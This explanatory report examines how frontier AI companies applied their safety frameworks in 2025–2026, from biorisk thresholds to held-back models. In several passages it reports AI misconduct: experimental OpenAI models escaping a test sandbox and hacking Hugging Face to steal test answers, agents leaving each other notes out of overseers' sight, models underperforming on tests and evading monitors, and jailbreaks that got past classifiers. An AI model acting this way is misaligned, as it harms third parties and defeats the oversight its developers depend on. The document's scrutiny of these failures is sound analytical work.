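Anthropic called its decision to apply the safeguards to Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", a phrase quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examines whether the tests supported the decision. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and said it might remove the safeguards if further study showed that the model was below it. But Anthropic's own policy required the safeguards once it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so the decision was less optional than "precautionary" suggests.

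This is a good example of a threshold leading to real protections. The condition existed beforehand, and Anthropic chose caution when it was unsure. It is weaker evidence that the policy could have stopped a launch, because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards early and did not have to choose between them and its schedule. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard that month to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

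### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced a new version of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly (Anthropic, 2026). It could no longer make a strong argument that a model's risk was low, but the test results weren't enough to make a strong one that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

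Evaluators can watch people try the work in a laboratory with the model's help. Much of what biologists know is tacit, such as how healthy cells look under a microscope, and a written plan doesn't test whether a model can teach it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024. The trial found no sign that Claude helped, but it had only eight participants and the tasks were fairly basic. The participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts thought.

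Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

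The five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it. They had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

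The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

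The partial results are more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for those models and users.

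On computer-based tests, AI helps beginners much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, reports that access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The exception was a task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People without AI did about as well on that task as those with it, perhaps because much of the models' usual benefit came from finding the right information.

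The laboratory work required more than finding information. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Users with more practice might have got better results from the same models.

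During the eight-week trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1. By the time the results came out on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both newer than any Claude model in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The results for people without AI will stay useful for longer because they show how hard the work is for a beginner. But a company deciding whether to release a new model next month can't wait for another such trial.

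### Claude Opus 4.6 and the next thresholds

Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 safeguards, so in February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the next thresholds. The biology threshold was the ability to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The automated tests were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on specialists and on trials with experts.

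In one of these trials, people with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had previously said that it would be an important warning sign if people using the model averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to help people avoid more errors before it causes concern. Anthropic said the new figure better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into laboratory work. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both figures, so the change did not affect the result. It could matter for a later model that falls between the two.

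The AI research threshold was harder to judge. To reach it, a model must be able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests. For example, it made a small language model train 34 times faster, while a fourfold speedup would take an expert four to eight hours. Anthropic concluded that these tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

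The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

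METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's later risk report and found several problems with this evidence (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent gave the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them. METR also objected to the threshold itself, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

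METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer, but some of the best evidence for it arrived after the release. METR also wasn't fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though Anthropic removed nothing.

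Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone". Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that ruling out the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the system for making these decisions had "broken down". He still thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, and that other companies' systems were worse.

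The decision had few practical consequences. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised reports to that standard for models more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after launch. Acting as if the model might be over the threshold is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it is much easier when the extra safeguard is a report rather than a costly security programme.

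### Weak elicitation, recognised tests and short deadlines

An evaluation can also miss a model's abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Allowing several attempts can matter a lot by itself, because a model that solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

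According to the same disclosure, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, partly to improve its elicitation, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. This loosened the rule, but a strict deadline provides little protection if it leads to rushed tests.

A newer difficulty is that models often recognise when someone is testing them. According to Mowshowitz's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, when Anthropic tried suppressing this awareness, the model became somewhat more likely to go along with harmful requests. This suggests that the model may behave slightly worse in real use than in tests.

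For capability thresholds, the greater worry is that a model might deliberately score badly. Researchers have seen models do this in artificial settings where a high score would have led to restrictions. Tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability are especially vulnerable, because evaluators take a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a model hiding it could score just as low. Anthropic found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had coherent, dangerous goals that would give it a reason to hide its abilities.

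But Anthropic also used Opus 4.6, "under time pressure", to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence its own assessment. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only one week with the model. Mowshowitz complained in his review that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. Anthropic's account shows that the schedule affected how it tested the model, but not that more time would have changed the result.

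### How errors add up over many releases

Even a fairly reliable review will eventually make a mistake if a company repeats it often enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and that the errors are independent. The chance that ten reviews in a row avoid this error is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 percent. So there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one wrong pass:

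1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Keeping the chance of at least one error across ten reviews to 5 percent requires an error rate of at most about 0.5 percent per review. Nobody knows the real error rate, and a survey of 16 people can't establish one that low. Ten reviews is not many, since Anthropic introduced at least ten models between May 2025 and July 2026.

Real reviews aren't independent, because a company tends to reuse its tests and assumptions. If all ten reviews shared a single flaw, the chance of any wrong pass would be closer to 5 percent, but that flaw could cause all ten models to pass wrongly.

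Anthropic's more recent reviews rely more on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, mainly concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, similarly compares it with Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons save time and are reasonable when the new model is no more capable. But they depend on the earlier assessment being right, so if Anthropic underestimated Fable 5, it may well have underestimated Opus 5 too.

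## AI releases where required safeguards were disputed or missing

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI of releasing models without doing everything their own safety frameworks required.

Many of these accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. It advocates stricter oversight, so its claims need checking against the companies' own documents. It accuses companies of choosing the convenient reading of an ambiguous rule, claiming an exception after a model has failed a clear rule, or not doing what they promised.

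### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, and it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's sets of cyber tests, which no earlier model had done. In one set, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

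At this level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against both misuse by customers and misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' wishes, for instance by sabotaging research.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, had other AI models monitor conversations, and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a prompt that got past these safeguards on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it could still detect and ban people who got past the safeguards. Its framework doesn't set a failure rate above which it must judge the risk unacceptable.

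OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets requirements for models with High cybersecurity capability, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

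### Which reading fits the framework

The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in a column describing the harm a High cyber model could cause. OpenAI warned there that a model able to escape its sandbox and monitoring could, together with long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards without making them conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI can fairly argue that each safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it, so a model that doesn't pose the risk doesn't need the safeguard.

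Other parts of the framework count against that argument. A separate table already covers long-range autonomy and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category, so the cyber requirement would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

Appendix C.2 is more damaging to OpenAI's case. It lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, including that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. If a model without autonomy were exempt from the start, there would be little reason to offer this claim as a way of meeting the requirement.

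Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to rule out long-range autonomy, or have other safeguards working, before its staff used the model widely, whereas under OpenAI's reading, it could wait until it had evidence of autonomy.

OpenAI could not easily have met the stricter standard. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. It had monitored its employees' use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this wouldn't be enough for a report on internal safeguards. So OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but without evidence of long-range autonomy, it treated the model as lacking it.

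The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks. In other tests, the model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, though it had been told not to. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research found the model better at sabotage than its predecessors and said its results might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's lack of capability. OpenAI may have been right that the model couldn't carry out a severe attack alone, but it hadn't shown this.

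Another possible argument, that OpenAI's internal use wasn't "large-scale", would have been hard to make even though the framework doesn't define the term. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described staff using early versions to improve training and support the model's deployment, and many of its researchers and engineers said that Codex had fundamentally changed their jobs.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety policies, summarised the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* when it came out in April 2025, before the dispute. He wrote that High cyber ability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. That supports the Midas Project, though the "probably" suggests that OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity.

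Overall, the Midas Project has the better reading of the rule, but its complaint needs qualifying because the rule covers use inside OpenAI rather than public release. OpenAI could have sold the model without misalignment safeguards if it had kept its own use small.

OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. In November 2025, it wrote in the system card for an earlier coding model that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It published its clarification only on the day it released a model to which the rule would have applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. OpenAI may have intended the narrower meaning all along, but outsiders can't check that.

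Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the disagreement before the launch. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### What California did about it

The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Fortune in February 2026 that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

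California has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did act over a later incident, in which experimental OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November, the state sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, accusing the company of misleading the public and developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

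Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan (2026) that OpenAI had justified the missing safeguards by saying its model lacked long-range autonomy, but that the models in the July attack clearly had it (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). The contrast shows how quickly a company's models can exceed the limits that justified an exemption, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

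### Exceptions claimed after the fact

xAI had a much clearer rule. Its August 2025 framework made a model's score on MASK a condition of deployment. MASK is a test of honesty that first establishes what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else. Under the rule, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time.

A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported MASK score of 71.9 percent. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

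This argument has some merit, because people don't usually ask a coding tool about the subjects on which MASK pressures a model to lie, so the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at work. But Gallagher describes the rule without mentioning an exception for coding models, and xAI could have included one when it published the framework a week earlier. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control of a model is greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. A model that misreports what it has done to someone's software could be more dangerous than a chatbot that lies in conversation.

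xAI's next disputed result was much closer to the line. Gallagher reports that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, just below the threshold. She must mean that it lied 49 percent of the time, since a model that was honest only 49 percent of the time could have been over the limit. The model passed, but only just. If xAI used about 1,000 questions, the size of MASK's public set, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 52 percent. A company that wanted to be confident of staying under 50 percent would need a lower score or a longer test.

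On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. In its framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google promises a further evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Gallagher compares this with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. The earlier version of Deep Think is a fairer comparison, and Google had reported 45.1 percent for it. The new score was still nearly double that, which is almost certainly a material increase. One puzzle test can't show that a model has become more dangerous, but the rule covers performance in general.

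A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Gallagher reports that after a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests on the update and that these supported releasing it.

If the second answer is accurate, Google may have followed its rule, because in the passage Gallagher quotes it promises to evaluate but does not promise to publish. The first answer would have been a poor excuse on its own, since the rule exists to cover improved versions of already tested models. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety. Gallagher infers, without stating it as fact, that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible. Google could settle the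 matter by publishing the dates and results of its tests.

### Late and missing documents

Broken promises to publish a document are easier to establish, because anyone can check whether it was published. xAI had agreed at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It released a draft that month, which Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders, and published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline. xAI's only defence would be that the draft met the commitment.

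Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify. Google released the model on March 25, 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card until April 16. That card had little detail, and Google published a fuller one on April 28. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases. Google said the delay was because the model was still "experimental".

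A model that anyone can use is public whatever Google calls it, so the label matters little. But Google's promise to the White House included no deadline, so the company was late only by the standard of its own earlier releases. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for a month before fuller test results appeared. The delay kept useful information from the public, because the results showed that the model had reached none of Google's thresholds but had set off an early warning for helping with cyberattacks.

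OpenAI faced a newer complaint of this kind in September 2026. That May, it had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

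OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with the law. It pointed to its evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer policy explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This answers part of the complaint, since the Preparedness Framework also covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the Midas Project says the framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so tests done under it can't simply replace the missing tiers.

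OpenAI may have assigned the tiers but failed to disclose them. If it never assigned them, it broke a clear written promise made weeks before the first of these releases.

### Evidence that competition set the timing

Each company had rivals, but only two of the cases offer more than that as evidence of competitive pressure.

| Case | Kind of failure | Evidence of competitive timing |
|---|---|---|
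| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | Ambiguous rule, read in the company's favour | Released just after a rival's model, as part of an effort to regain the lead in coding |
| **Grok Code Fast 1** | Exception claimed afterwards | None public |
| **Deep Think update** | Exception claimed, then a claim of compliance that outsiders can't check | None beyond rivals' releases the week before |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Late documents, without a written deadline | A Google manager linked faster releases to keeping up with the industry |
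| **OpenAI's risk tiers** | Promised assessments missing from public documents | None public |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself* reported that the model beat Anthropic's "just-released" Opus 4.6 by 12 percentage points on a coding benchmark. Nolan described the launch as part of an effort to reclaim OpenAI's lead. This competition gave OpenAI a plausible reason not to wait, but the missing safeguards concerned internal use, and no public document shows that anyone proposed delaying the launch to build them.

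OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI didn't invoke this procedure for GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued instead that the safeguards had never been required, which meant it didn't have to meet any of these conditions.

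Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that Google was deliberately releasing models faster to keep up with the industry. She didn't say this was why the safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. Still, Google was publishing models faster than reports about them, and a company under less pressure could have held the model for three weeks until the first model card was ready.

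### How often companies keep their promises

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies follow their frameworks. Several groups have scored companies more systematically, but they measured slightly different things.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, comes closest to measuring compliance. They scored what 16 companies had disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises that companies made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

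Wang and colleagues used only public information, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also score zero. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. The White House promises are also older and vaguer than the safety frameworks, and don't tie particular safeguards to particular thresholds.

In a study published in December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. The scores measure the quality of the written policies, not whether the companies follow them.

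The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, also from December 2025, graded eight companies and gave none of them above a C+. The grades cover safety frameworks along with other matters, such as governance and information sharing, so a low grade doesn't mean that a company broke its own rules.

According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped write, found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. To calculate a compliance rate, a reviewer would have to list every release a rule applied to, including those nobody complained about, and see the company's internal evidence for each. The reviewer could then check when Google tested Deep Think, or whether OpenAI ever assigned its risk tiers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the reviewer would also need the authority to decide what the rule meant.

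## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: models held back

Two decisions in 2026 are the best evidence that safety concerns can delay a frontier AI model. In April, Anthropic chose not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. In August, OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. The Astra decision is the more direct test of a capability gate because OpenAI had already published a rule for Critical models.

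### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker with the same model could have found these flaws too.

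Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 2, extended access to about 150 more organisations.

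The defenders' head start was probably short. Digital Today reported that by April 30 the UK AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the institute's hardest set of hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos 68.6 percent. The difference is too small to mean much, so a rival had roughly matched Mythos within weeks of the announcement.

On June 9, nine weeks after that announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to approved users. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, but with classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and had found none. But the UK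 AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards were too broad. The schedule therefore mattered, but the main drawback of hurrying was that the classifiers blocked users' harmless requests. Accepting overly broad safeguards is a better way to save time than testing less.

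Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the flaw was minor, since even much weaker models could produce the same attack code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

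The government's order is a rare case of an outsider stopping a frontier model, but it wasn't a gate in the usual sense, because nobody had said in advance how serious a jailbreak would have to be to trigger it. Anthropic therefore could not have known what it had to show.

Anthropic still restricts the version without full safeguards. It offers the latest one, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations.

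### Whether Anthropic's policy required the restriction

In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the model for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in every category. Hacking had no category of its own, which Zvi Mowshowitz later called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

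Anthropic could therefore have released Mythos Preview without breaking its policy. The restriction is good evidence that the company's leaders were willing to hold back a valuable product, but it is weak evidence of whether the policy could make them do so. A voluntary decision like this depends on who runs the company and how much it needs the money.

In April, Anthropic made wider release conditional on developing safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. Anthropic did substantial work to meet the condition before the June release, but the condition included no measurable standard, and Anthropic judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

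Anthropic may have had other reasons for a limited launch. In June it rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans, partly because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. Limited capacity might also have made a full launch difficult in April, when the model cost more than twice as much to use. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell also attracts publicity. No public document shows that either reason affected the decision, and the security reasons are convincing enough without them.

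Critics have questioned whether Anthropic followed its RSP during the limited release. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Anthropic published its discussion on April 7, after many partners had been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the discussion was due earlier. That depends on whether early access for selected partners counts as deployment, which is debatable. The delay didn't expose the public to the model, but outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's reasoning until after partners had access.

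### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case began in July 2026 with a cybersecurity test inside a closed environment. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and a stronger model that it had not released. Nolan reported that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

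The models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that AI agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board the company didn't know about. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought the models were pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term scheme.

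Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. It later tested the safeguards that it applied to customers' use at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If those tests are right, OpenAI already had adequate protections but hadn't applied them to its own experiments. A gate at release can't prevent this kind of harm, because the harm occurs before release.

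### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

Astra was a separate model and took no part in the attack. The sequence was:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **July** | Other OpenAI models break into Hugging Face |
| **August 7** | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| **August 18** | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is on hold |
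| **August 28** | The large run restarts |
| **September 1** | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| **September 3** | OpenAI releases Astra |

After several days of tests, OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of August 6 and published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. It paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

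OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause applied to models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run was on hold. The new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. Staff are supposed to stop the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm from the system is false.

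By September 1 there was strong evidence that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### The evidence that Astra was safe to release

OpenAI had to show that criminals couldn't use Astra for serious attacks and that the model wouldn't launch one by itself. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, so the remaining 8.5 percent is less worrying than it would be if refusals were the only protection.

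For the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on the July attack. It gave models some of the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with chances to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

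These are large improvements, but over a model that had just helped attack another company, which is a low standard. A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures, which matter in a popular model that performs millions of tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem on September 9, six days after the release, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

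OpenAI reported a more serious weakness on the day of release. Its monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra mostly did this when instructed to, and is less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But monitoring was supposed to catch what Astra's training missed, and it works less well on Astra than on its predecessor.

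Astra's ability to underperform undetected didn't affect its cyber classification, because it had already scored high enough to be rated Critical. The ability could matter for other dangers that OpenAI tries to rule out with low scores.

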